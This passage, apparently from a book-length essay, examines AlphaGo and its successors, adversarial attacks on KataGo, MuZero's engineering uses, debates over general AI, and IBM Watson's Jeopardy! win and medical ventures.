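*Q* is the average result of the simulations through that move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. *P* is the probability that the policy network gives the move. The visits are counts of earlier simulations, and *c* is a constant that sets how much to explore. The second half of the formula is a bonus for moves that have had few visits but to which the policy network gives a high probability.

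Suppose a position has only three legal moves, 100 simulations have passed through it, and *c* is 5, the value DeepMind used in AlphaGo's first match against a professional.

| Move | *Q* | *P* | Visits | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.20 | 0.60 | 70 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| B | +0.10 | 0.39 | 30 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| C | 0 (untried) | 0.01 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Move A has the best average so far, but the next simulation goes to B, which has had fewer visits than its probability justifies. If B's average stays at +0.10, it gets seven visits before A's total is higher again. Move C's bonus grows as the other moves are visited, and C gets its first try after about 35 more simulations. If that try comes out at −0.3, the search will not return to C for more than 500 simulations. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. This is safer than playing the one with the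 best average, which may rest on a few lucky results.

Alpha-beta pruning skips only moves that provably don't matter, while AlphaGo skips most moves because a trained network gives them low scores. AlphaGo is a version of Shannon's selective "Type B" program in which the selection is learned instead of programmed.

Although the self-play network was the stronger player, DeepMind used the network that imitated people for *P* because it worked better in the search. Silver and colleagues suggest that it did so because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the self-play network had learned to concentrate on the single best one. AlphaGo therefore learned which moves to consider from human players, and learned to judge who was winning mostly from its own games.

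### The match with Lee Sedol

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. No program had beaten a professional in an even game on the full-sized board before, and many experts had thought that was at least ten years away. Fan was well below the world's best, though. In March 2016, in Seoul, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

The most famous move of the match was move 37 of the second game, when AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Professional players would not have considered playing there, and several commentators took the move for a mistake, but it turned out to be very good. Cade Metz reported in *Wired* that AlphaGo put the chance of a person playing there at about 1 in 10,000. A program that only imitated people would never have chosen it. But the rule above eventually gives even an improbable move some visits, and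 if the results are good, *Q* rises and more visits follow. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, but after this move he said, "Surely AlphaGo is creative."

He was right that AlphaGo could find good moves even when its human examples were evidence against them. It is less clear what this shows about general ability, because the move came from a value network trained only on Go positions and a search that used the exact rules of Go. Neither could have been used to play noughts and crosses. Lee won the fourth game with a surprising move of his own, the 78th, after which AlphaGo played several plainly bad moves.

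### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind then removed most of the human contribution. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games. It combined the policy and value networks into one and dropped the quick games played to the end. It also dropped the older program's hand-designed inputs, such as the number of stones a move would capture.

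AlphaGo Zero learned by imitating its own search. In any position, the search usually recommends better moves than the network does alone, because it has looked ahead. So training adjusts the network to agree with the search, which makes the next search better still. More exactly, the network outputs move probabilities *p* and a predicted result *v*. The search produces its own move probabilities *π*, and the game ends with a result *z*, which is +1 or −1. Training reduces

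(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

plus a small penalty that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when *p* matches *π*.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. The team also trained a network of the same design on human games, which predicted professionals' moves better but played worse than the self-taught one. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human sequences, then dropped some of them for previously unknown variations. It learned about "ladders" only late in training. A ladder is a chase across the board that ends in a capture, and people learn about it in their first lessons.

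The program still needed its search. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. On this scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The network alone was slightly weaker than the program that had beaten Fan Hui.

AlphaZero, which followed in December 2017, removed most of what was still specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value, which isn't true of chess. AlphaZero did not use these symmetries, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes nearly identical settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The programmers still had to supply each game's rules and a way to represent its board and moves.

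AlphaZero beat leading programs at chess, shogi and Go. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, a champion program of the same type as Deep Blue, it won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. AlphaZero had learned chess in about nine hours, though on thousands of specialized processors.

DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the network that played chess could not play Go. But the learning method, unlike most of Deep Blue, carried over to new board games with little change, and DeepMind and others have since applied it well beyond board games. All three games, though, share some convenient features: exact rules that a program can simulate, no hidden information, and a definite result.

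### Fewer positions, but more work on each

*AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that the program examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with roughly 60 million for Stockfish. It estimates that a human grandmaster examines hundreds per move. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told VentureBeat that a grandmaster probably looks at only about 100.

The 2017 paper calls AlphaZero's selective search "arguably a more 'human-like' approach". The search concentrates on promising moves, one of the abilities McCarthy had found lacking in computer chess. It also comes closer than Deep Blue to what Dreyfus called zeroing in, because the network picks out a few moves before the program starts examining possible continuations.

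The smaller number of positions AlphaZero examined can be misleading, however, because running its large neural network on each one took far more computation than Stockfish's evaluation did. AlphaZero also still examined 60,000 positions a second, hundreds of times as many as a grandmaster examines in a whole move. And it needed millions of practice games, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime.

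### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

Looking inside the network is a better way to judge its likeness to human thought. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues took concepts that chess players use, such as whether the king is safe or a piece is under threat, and computed a score for each concept in many positions. They then tested whether a simple linear formula could predict those scores from the network's activity at different layers and stages of training.

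The predictions worked for many of the concepts, and they became much better as training went on. The weights that the network's evaluation gave to each type of piece also moved closer to the conventional ones, in which a rook is worth about five pawns. Nobody had told AlphaZero any of this. It had apparently come to represent things that people also found useful, because they help to predict who will win.

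A formula that predicts king safety from the network's activity shows that the network contains this information, but not that AlphaZero uses it to choose moves. The researchers had to start from concepts people already have, so they could find only the part of AlphaZero's knowledge that overlaps with ours.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for chess knowledge in AlphaZero that humans may lack. They searched its network's activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero chose from worse ones. They kept the patterns that were rare in human games and that they could teach to a weaker version of AlphaZero through examples. Then they gave four top grandmasters puzzles based on these patterns, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

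The study tested only four players, and without a comparison group, some of their gain could have come from practice. Still, the result suggests that experts can learn at least some of the chess knowledge that makes AlphaZero strong. Kasparov could not have learned much from Deep Blue's success, because its advantage was its speed.

### A strong program that loses to a weak one

KataGo is a free Go program that learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. In July 2026 it played a three-game match in Seoul against Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player. Shin lost the first game and won the next two with a two-stone handicap, starting with two stones already on the board. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, puts the value of this handicap at about 17 points. KataGo also had only 20 seconds for each move and could not compute while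 Shin was thinking. Shin had five hours plus extra time, yet he said he had thought at one point that he was losing the second game. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, gives his winning margin in the last game as 11.5 points, less than the handicap had given him. The match is therefore good evidence that KataGo plays ordinary Go better than any human, although some headlines announced that a human had overcome AI.

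An earlier version of KataGo was also much stronger than any human, yet it lost nearly every game to an opponent that plays Go badly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained this opponent solely to beat KataGo. It started from random play and learned much as AlphaZero does, except that it played against progressively stronger fixed versions of KataGo instead of itself. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

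The first attacker won by getting KataGo to end the game too early, under a scoring rule made for computer Go. This worked only when KataGo did little or no searching, and the researchers blocked it with a simple fix. They then trained a second attacker against the repaired program, and it found a much more serious weakness. KataGo rates one unusual kind of large group as safe when it is in danger, and corrects this only when it is too late to save the stones.

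The attacks won more than 97% of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman. Search makes KataGo far stronger in normal play, but the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo used 10 million search visits per move. The attacker also beat other strong Go programs that it had not trained against, and human experts learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats.

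KataGo's judgement is excellent in the kinds of positions that arise when it plays itself, but can be terrible in a kind that such games rarely produce. A person who can beat every professional can also be relied on to beat a weak amateur, because both wins take the same abilities, but KataGo's results show that we can't assume this of machines. Wang and colleagues had expected KataGo to be an unusually hard target, since it is far above human level and trains against an opponent that is always trying to beat it.

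The comparison with people isn't entirely fair. Nobody has trained a program on a vast number of games against an unchanging copy of a human player, and people have blind spots too, as optical illusions show. The clearest difference is that a professional who lost a large group this way would work out what had happened and be careful in the next game. KataGo's network does not change between games, so it keeps losing this way until someone retrains it.

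Even retraining has not fully solved the problem. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be Adversarially Robust?* (2024):

- KataGo's developers had trained it on positions, set up by hand, that showed the weakness.
- The researchers alternated between training a new attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for several rounds.
- They also replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a design that processes the board quite differently.

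Some of these defences worked against existing attackers, but none withstood a new attacker trained to beat the defended program. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original one. KataGo had learned to handle the examples it was shown, but apparently not the general idea behind them, which a good human player can understand after seeing it once or twice. The vision transformer also failed, which suggests that the weakness isn't specific to one network design.

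OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program that Chollet criticizes because ordinary players learned to beat it, also had trouble with unfamiliar opponents. Like AlphaZero, it learned by self-play, but it chose its actions directly from a network without a tree search. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0, and OpenAI then let the public play against it for a few days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games, and that only 29 of about 3,200 teams ever beat it. Few teams found the weakness, but a team that found a winning approach could keep using it, which was hard to tell from the win rate alone.

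## What AlphaGo's methods achieved outside Go

DeepMind's founders wanted to build general AI, and they used Go to test methods they hoped to apply elsewhere. In early 2016 Hassabis argued that AlphaGo was a more general advance than Deep Blue because its techniques were not specific to Go. This is the best-known version of the claim that solving a narrow task can contribute to general AI, and we now have ten years of evidence for judging it.

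### How much of the win came from the algorithm

The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage urged caution in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) the day before the match with Lee began. He tried to separate the new algorithm's contribution to the win over Fan Hui from that of hardware, data and effort. A better algorithm may help with other problems, but running a Go program on a bigger computer only improves its Go.

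Hardware alone made a large difference. AlphaGo's smallest version, with 48 CPUs and one GPU, had an Elo rating of about 2,200, only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs. The largest, with 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, was rated well over 3,000. The gap between them is roughly that between an amateur and a professional. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, including experts on computer Go, while Facebook had one or two working on a rival program. The win was also less sudden than the press suggested. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was about a year too early.

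Brundage concluded that AI researchers were mostly finding "general approaches for building narrow systems", and that this need not bring them much closer to general ones. He said he would think more highly of the methods if self-play turned out to be enough without human games, or if the same kinds of network reached superhuman level in other games. Both happened in 2017, with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. AlphaGo Zero also played on a single machine with four of Google's AI chips, although generating its practice games took far more chips. So the methods were better than a sceptic could have known in March 2016. But each network still played only one game, as one would expect from Brundage's distinction.

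### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, also saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence about general AI. He and the economist Robin Hanson had long debated "foom", a scenario in which one AI system improves so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson expected AI to depend on a great deal of accumulated knowledge and on specialized parts from many companies, while Yudkowsky expected the basic design, or architecture, to matter more.

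Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that the evidence favoured his side of the debate with Hanson. On Hanson's view, the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries should have prevented rapid gains, but DeepMind discarded all of it and the program got stronger. One laboratory did this with a simple design and without a market of suppliers. Within about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any AI improving itself.

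Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI. He argued that if even general systems could only advance slowly and one field at a time, systems without general ability should not have been advancing like this. He expected the reply that Go is a closed world in which a program can practise against itself, and answered that people had the same closed world and still needed centuries to learn the game. He said that anyone who thought the real world would be much harder for an AI to learn should state that assumption openly and watch for evidence against it.

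Hanson had answered an earlier version of the argument on his blog, Overcoming Bias, after the first AlphaGo. He argued that a single product sometimes improves in a big jump because a small team has a good idea and keeps it secret, while a nation improves steadily because its progress is the sum of many innovations that people share. He took general AI to mean near-human competence at almost every mental task that matters to an economy, so it would be broad in the way a nation is. A Go program is narrow, like most software products, and a big jump in one such product is not unusual. Before changing his mind, he wanted to see a dataset of software projects showing that innovations in AI are unusually large and general.

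Replying to the 2017 post, he accepted that AlphaGo Zero was an impressive new tool. But he argued that programmers already have many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. They solve most problems by combining these tools in complicated ways, and most of the work is in managing the complications, which one more tool doesn't change. He thought that at past rates of progress human-level AI might take centuries, which now looks far too long.

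The essay *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018) argues that Go has every property that makes a task easy to learn, apart from its huge number of possible moves. This gives reason to doubt how much success at Go shows about progress on other tasks.

I think Hanson was right that AlphaGo Zero could settle little. His view already allowed for big jumps in narrow products, so seeing one was hardly evidence against it. The size of the jump is also disputed. In a later discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano says Yudkowsky is still overestimating it, and asks whether the switch to neural networks is even a noticeable jump on a graph of chess programs' strength over time.

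A simple design that suddenly became good at many things would be better evidence. Hanson said that large single innovations that greatly improved a system could change his view, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo later suggested that OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 fitted the description. They combined a standard network design with a lot of computation, and beat many specialized programs without further training. This supports Yudkowsky's view on architecture much more strongly than Go did.

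Hanson's view on whether teams would keep their advances to themselves has held up better. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) traces a recent technique in which developers train several specialist models and then train one model to learn from them all. It first appeared in the Chinese model MiMo-V2-Flash, and the makers of DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models have since adopted it.

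### MuZero learns a model of its own

Chollet wrote in 2019 that he knew of no application of DeepMind's Go work outside board games. One obstacle was that AlphaZero needed exact rules.

DeepMind removed this requirement in MuZero, which it published in *Nature* in 2020. MuZero has three trained parts:

- *h*₀ = *f*(*s*) turns what the system observes, *s*, into a list of numbers, *h*₀.
- (*h*ₖ₊₁, *r*ₖ) = *g*(*h*ₖ, *a*) predicts the next list of numbers and the immediate reward if the system takes action *a*.
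- (*p*ₖ, *v*ₖ) = *q*(*h*ₖ) gives each action a probability and predicts the total reward still to come.

The tree search works as in AlphaZero, except that it moves from one *h* to the next without using the real rules. *h* only has to contain whatever helps to predict rewards, values and good actions, so it need not be a picture of the board. MuZero learned Go, chess and shogi this way, and also dozens of Atari video games, for which DeepMind had no rules it could use for planning. It still needed separate training for each game.

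DeepMind then tried MuZero on engineering problems at Google. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) lists improvements of about 4% each in video compression and in the use of memory on AI chips. The papers behind these figures show how much of the system DeepMind had to rebuild for each problem.

### Video compression

When a program compresses a video, it chooses a number from 0 to 255 for each frame. A lower number preserves more detail but makes the file larger. The program has to plan ahead to get the best picture within a target size. If a video starts with someone talking and ends with a football match, a program that uses too much of that size on the talking will have too little left for the match.

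Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, trained MuZero to choose these numbers. The learning rule and the search needed little change, but the score had to change. Go ends in a win or a loss, whereas video compression requires balancing quality against size, and some videos are much harder to fit within a size limit than others. A standard way of combining the two goals was difficult to tune and gave poor results.

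The researchers turned video compression into a game with wins and losses by scoring each of MuZero's attempts against its earlier ones. For each video and target size, they kept a running average of its results. If the new attempt and the average both stayed within the target, MuZero got +1 for better quality than the average and −1 for worse. If either exceeded it, MuZero got +1 for a smaller excess than the average and −1 for a larger one. As MuZero improved, the average it had to beat improved too.

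The researchers also had to design new networks to read statistics about each video frame, and found that the networks needed to predict several extra quantities to learn how the compressor behaves. Tree search helped to train the network, but they left it out when they tested the finished system because it would have taken too long, so the network made its choices alone.

On 3,062 five-second video clips, MuZero's files were on average 4.7% smaller than the standard method's at the same quality, and a variant saved 6.3%, with quality measured by comparing pixels. By a measure designed to match viewers' judgements, the variant saved only 1.9%. Dean's 4% matches the saving that DeepMind announced after trying the system on part of YouTube's traffic. MuZero exceeded the target size in 20% of cases, compared with 64% for the standard method. The same network handled videos it had not trained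 on, so it generalized well within this one task.

### Memory on AI chips

Google's AI chips have a small, fast memory and a large, slow one. Before a program runs, a compiler (software that prepares it for the chip) decides which blocks of data to keep in the fast memory and when. Google's compiler made these decisions using rules that experts had refined over years.

In *Optimizing Memory Mapping Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Sazanovich and colleagues (2023) turned the problem into a single-player game. The player goes through the blocks in order and has up to three options for each: copy it into fast memory, keep a copy already there, or leave it in slow memory. Limiting the options this way was an important human design choice, because a direct version of the game would have offered about 10¹² options at each step.

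The researchers built a new network to read a map of the memory. A decision can lead, thousands of steps later, to a position with no legal move, so their agent keeps a safe earlier position to go back to. Compiling a program can take tens of minutes, too long to do after every practice game, so they replaced the real score with a reward for the estimated time each placement would save.

The researchers trained a new agent from scratch for each of 60 programs, for up to 24 hours. The agents made 33 programs faster, one by 87%, but slowed another to less than half its former speed. The average gain was 0.59%. Dean's figure of 4% comes from running the agent and the old compiler rules side by side and keeping the faster result.

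This explains the gap between the averages. If an agent makes one program 20% faster and another 18% slower, its average gain is 1%. If the engineers keep the old version of the second program, the average is 10%. That is a sensible way to use such an agent, since nobody has to accept a slower program, but the 4% comes from combining MuZero with human expertise. In the cases where the agent did worst, the estimated time saved was a poor guide to the program's actual speed. Go doesn't have this problem, because counting the board gives the true result.

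### Gains from specialized versions

Dean puts the improvements at 5–30% where DeepMind specialized AlphaGo's methods for one problem. AlphaTensor searched for ways to multiply matrices in fewer steps, AlphaDev for faster sorting and hashing routines, and AlphaChip for better layouts of the parts on a chip. She also includes AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems. The percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared. The systems also differ in how closely they resemble AlphaGo. AlphaTensor and AlphaDev use a tree search derived from AlphaZero's, while AlphaChip learned by reinforcement to place one part after another, without a tree search or an opponent.

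Chollet's 2019 remark is therefore out of date, though the applications have much in common with board games. In each, a computer can easily try out a long series of choices and score the result. People had to devise a score or a set of moves for problems that lacked a convenient one. None of these systems can do another's task without new training.

They have still helped general AI a little by saving computation. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and Google's AI chips run its language models, so faster multiplication and better use of memory make this work cheaper. Wang and colleagues' agent sped up AlphaTensor itself by 5.8%, among other programs. Savings like these are worth a lot to a company with Google's computing bill, though a company can also get 5% more computation by buying it.

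### Did AlphaGo lead to AlphaFold?

The most important achievement credited to AlphaGo is AlphaFold 2, which in 2020 largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for it. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) presents AlphaFold 2 as the first in a series of scientific breakthroughs that AlphaGo set off. Dean thinks that AlphaFold does not seem to inherit AlphaGo's ideas, despite the similar name.

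AlphaFold 2's design supports Dean on the method. The system starts with a protein's sequence and looks up related sequences from other organisms. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. One part of a neural network works out such relations between all pairs of positions, and a second part places the atoms in space. The system then feeds its answer back through the network a few times to refine it.

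DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 to predict protein structures, mainly using ones that biologists had determined by experiment. It also used some of the system's own confident predictions as extra training examples. This slightly resembles how AlphaGo Zero learned from its own output, except that AlphaGo Zero first used search to improve that output. AlphaFold 2 does not use tree search, self-play or trial-and-error learning from rewards. Both systems use deep neural networks, but AlphaGo's developers had taken those from work on image recognition.

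Hassabis's main claim is that when AlphaGo won in Seoul, he knew the technology was ready for scientific problems. He writes that DeepMind started with protein folding. AlphaGo may well have given the company the confidence, reputation and staff to take this on. If so, that may have contributed more than any of the algorithms did. This is hard to check, because other groups were already applying neural networks to proteins and we can't know what DeepMind would have done after a defeat.

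The same disagreement comes up over AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to computer code and an automatic test selects the better versions. Hassabis compares this to AlphaGo's search for the best move. Here too, Dean doubts that the system descends from AlphaGo. Both systems propose options and test them, but programmers were doing that long before 2016.

AlphaFold is another narrow system, and Hassabis calls DeepMind's scientific models "highly specialized". He suggests that they can contribute to general AI as tools, with a general system running AlphaFold when it needs a protein's structure. Such tools would extend what the system can do, as a calculator does for a person, but the system would have to know when to use them.

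### How much of AlphaGo is in language models

Hassabis also writes that the latest versions of Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, use some of the techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, though he doesn't say which. He writes that AlphaGo's search and planning will be critical for general AI.

Reinforcement learning is a large part of how companies now train language models. Lambert says that on balance it uses more computation than the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. But it usually works differently from AlphaGo Zero's training, as Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* explains. A language model may write more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before anyone checks its answer, and the training then has to work out which tokens helped. AlphaGo Zero's search recommends a better choice at every move, so the network gets a specific correction each time.

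Language models are usually trained by a method closer to the crude rule that the first AlphaGo used in self-play, which made every move in a won game more likely. AlphaGo helped to show what this rule, called REINFORCE, could do with enough computation, but the rule dates from 1992, long before AlphaGo.

Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's main developers, thinks language models lack the most valuable part of AlphaGo. 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, summarizes his argument. AlphaGo found move 37 through search, whereas a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering is still predicting one token after another, with no separate mechanism to check the result. Graepel concludes that language models don't reason. He has left DeepMind to build a system that explicitly records what is established, what is in doubt and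 what has been ruled out, as AlphaGo's search tree did for moves.

David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto objected that people fail Graepel's tests too. He said we have no open record of our beliefs, can't separate our knowledge from our reasoning, and often invent explanations afterwards. Graepel answered that people do reason badly on their own, but much better with pen and paper and the scientific method. Duvenaud replied that a language model with similar tools should then be able to reason as well.

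I find Duvenaud more convincing about the word "reasoning". But whichever word we use, Graepel's description of how the models work matters to the claim about AlphaGo's contribution. If he is right, the broadest AI systems so far did not use the tree search that produced move 37, so AlphaGo's distinctive method can't have been a necessary step toward them.

Language models have also helped with work on Go. In 2026 Eric Jang, formerly a robotics researcher at Google, rebuilt AlphaGo as a personal project, using a language model to write code. He says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that work that once took a team of scientists and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing. Part of the saving comes from KataGo, whose developer cut the computation needed to train a strong Go program by a factor of 40.

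### The bitter lesson

In a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton drew a more general conclusion from Go. He saw the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Eventually someone overtakes them with search or learning, two general methods that improve as computers get faster. The lesson is bitter because the researchers' insight turns out to matter so little.

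Dreyfus thought we would have reason to expect more from a program if it solved problems the way people do. Sutton holds nearly the opposite view. He thinks programs written to imitate human thought are the ones that stop improving, because minds are too complicated for us to describe and we build in only our own simplified idea of how we think. He wants machines that can discover things as we do, rather than machines filled with what we have already discovered. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, is an example of the kind of program he favors.

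The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that the successes Sutton admired still relied on a great deal of human ingenuity, applied in a different place. People designed image-recognition networks to recognize an object anywhere in a picture, labelled the pictures, and designed special chips. Brooks added that computers were no longer getting faster at the old rate. He also argued that methods needing so many examples must be missing something, because children learn from far fewer.

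The two engineering projects support Brooks on this point. MuZero's learning rule was general, but people had to devise the self-competition score and the three memory options, and the old compiler rules were still better on many programs. Sutton could answer that his lesson is about the long run, and that MuZero worked without rules that AlphaZero had needed. This is a fair answer, but it makes his lesson hard to refute, because any counterexample might disappear with faster computers.

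Winning with Sutton's methods doesn't necessarily lead to general AI, even if he is right about which methods win. Deep Blue fits his pattern, and almost nothing carried over from it. Of his two methods, learning has carried over to other tasks much more than search has. The video compressor ran without a tree search once DeepMind had trained it, and AlphaFold 2 never had one.

Sutton doesn't fully accept language models as another victory for the bitter lesson, although they look like one. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that they use enormous amounts of computation, but he regards their learning from human writing as another way of building in human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. More recently, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and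 Javed argue there that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so a system has to keep learning for as long as it is in use. AlphaGo also fails this requirement, because it learned from its own games in a perfect simulator and had stopped learning by the time it played Lee.

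## Two tests of language: Jeopardy! and the Winograd schemas

Everyday language lacks the exact rules that let a program simulate chess and Go, and understanding it seems to take wide knowledge of the world. In the 2010s machines passed two tests that seemed to require that knowledge. IBM's computer Watson won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and in 2019 language models came close to human scores on the Winograd schemas, a collection of short puzzles about pronouns. Critics said that both kinds of machine had succeeded by tricks, without understanding anything, but the two methods developed very differently afterward.

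### How Watson answered a clue

On *Jeopardy!*, the host reads out a clue and the first of three contestants to press a buzzer gets to answer. A wrong answer costs money, so a player has to judge within about three seconds how likely an answer is to be right. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues explain in *Building Watson* (2010) that IBM wanted a challenge as famous as Deep Blue's but more relevant to its business. They studied nearly 2,000 past games and found that winners typically answered 40–50% of the clues and got 85–95% of those right. IBM's existing question-answering system, one of the best of its day, got 13% right on a sample of 500 clues.

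The clues were too varied for a hand-built database. In 20,000 of them, the team found 2,500 different types of answer, such as "country" or "maneuver", and the 200 most common types covered less than half of the clues. Watson could look up the answer directly in a database for fewer than 2%. It worked mainly from stored text, including encyclopedias, dictionaries, news reports and books, and had no internet connection during play. It went through these steps:

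1. Analyse the clue to find the words that stand for the answer, such as "he" or "this country", and the type of answer they call for.
2. Search the stored text and extract several hundred candidate answers.
3. Discard the weakest with quick tests, leaving about 100.
4. Search again for passages that mention each remaining candidate together with the words of the clue, and run more than 50 separate scoring programs on this evidence.
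5. Merge candidates that mean the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combine each one's scores into a single confidence.
6. Press the buzzer if the confidence is high enough, given the state of the game.

One clue was "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974." Watson's searches produced Richard Nixon as a candidate and found the passage "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." One scoring program counted the words that the clue and the passage shared, and another measured the longest stretches that matched, such as the date. Neither could separate Nixon from Ford, because both names are in the passage. A third program compared the grammar of the clue and the passage. The clue is about someone who was pardoned, and in the passage that person is Nixon, so Ford got a lower score.

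Watson learned how much weight to give each score from past clues with known answers. In simplified form, the calculation is

confidence = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)), where *z* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a score and each *w* is a learned weight. Suppose Nixon and Ford both score 0.8 for shared words and 0.7 for matching stretches, but Nixon scores 0.9 for grammar and Ford scores 0.1. If the weights are 1, 1 and 4, and *w*₀ is −4, then *z* is 1.1 for Nixon and −2.1 for Ford. That gives a confidence of 75% for Nixon and 11% for Ford.

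Unlike Watson, a human contestant who knows the answer usually just remembers it, often before pressing the buzzer. Watson's procedure took two hours per clue on a single processor, so IBM spread it over 2,500 processor cores to cut the time to a few seconds.

In January 2011 Watson played Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's greatest champions. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, watched from the audience at IBM's laboratory. Watson won with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. Its speed on the buzzer contributed to the margin. Its best-known mistake was answering "Toronto" to a clue about Chicago's airports in the category "U.S. Cities". Watson's confidence in that answer was only 14%, and it had bet little. A person would have ruled out Toronto immediately, but Watson treated the category as just one piece of evidence among others.

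The philosopher John Searle wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that Watson did not understand the questions or know it had won. He was probably right, but that did not settle what else Watson's method could do.

### Watson goes into medicine

IBM described Watson as a first step into "cognitive systems", which it called a new era of computing. Mitchell uses this description as an example of the first-step fallacy, but IBM had some evidence on its side. In 2008 the team tried Watson on questions from TREC, a long-running research competition whose questions are much plainer than *Jeopardy!* clues. Watson got about 35% right without any changes. The team then spent a few weeks adding parts from two older systems and retraining the weights on TREC questions, and the score rose above 60%. The older systems, which were designed for TREC, scored below 50%. So Watson's general design did carry over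 to another set of factual questions after people adapted it.

IBM's most ambitious plans were in medicine. In 2012 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began working with the company on a system to advise doctors on cancer treatment. By the time University of Texas auditors examined the project in 2016, it had cost about $62 million, including about $39 million paid to IBM, and doctors were not using the system to treat patients. The hospital had also moved to new electronic records software, and nobody had connected the system to it. The auditors reviewed contracts and spending, and said they were not judging the science.

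IBM developed another adviser, Watson for Oncology, with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and sold it to hospitals in several countries. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the program sorted possible treatments into those it recommended, those worth considering and those to avoid. At a hospital in Bengaluru, India, the treatment chosen by a panel of doctors was in one of the first two groups for 93% of 638 breast cancer patients. The health news site STAT reported that a Danish hospital dropped the program after finding that its doctors agreed with it in only about a third of cases. Even the Bengaluru result showed only that the program agreed with doctors, not that it helped patients live longer.

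In 2018 STAT obtained internal IBM documents that described some of the program's recommendations as "unsafe and incorrect". The documents showed that doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had trained it largely on invented patients, 635 for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer. For one hypothetical patient with lung cancer and severe bleeding, the program suggested a drug that can cause severe bleeding.

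IBM also spent about $4 billion on companies that held health data. In January 2022 it agreed to sell most of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners for a little over $1 billion, according to press reports. These sums reflect the business more than the quiz machine, because much of what IBM bought and sold was data and medical-imaging software. IBM had also put the Watson name on many products that had little in common with the system that won *Jeopardy!*.

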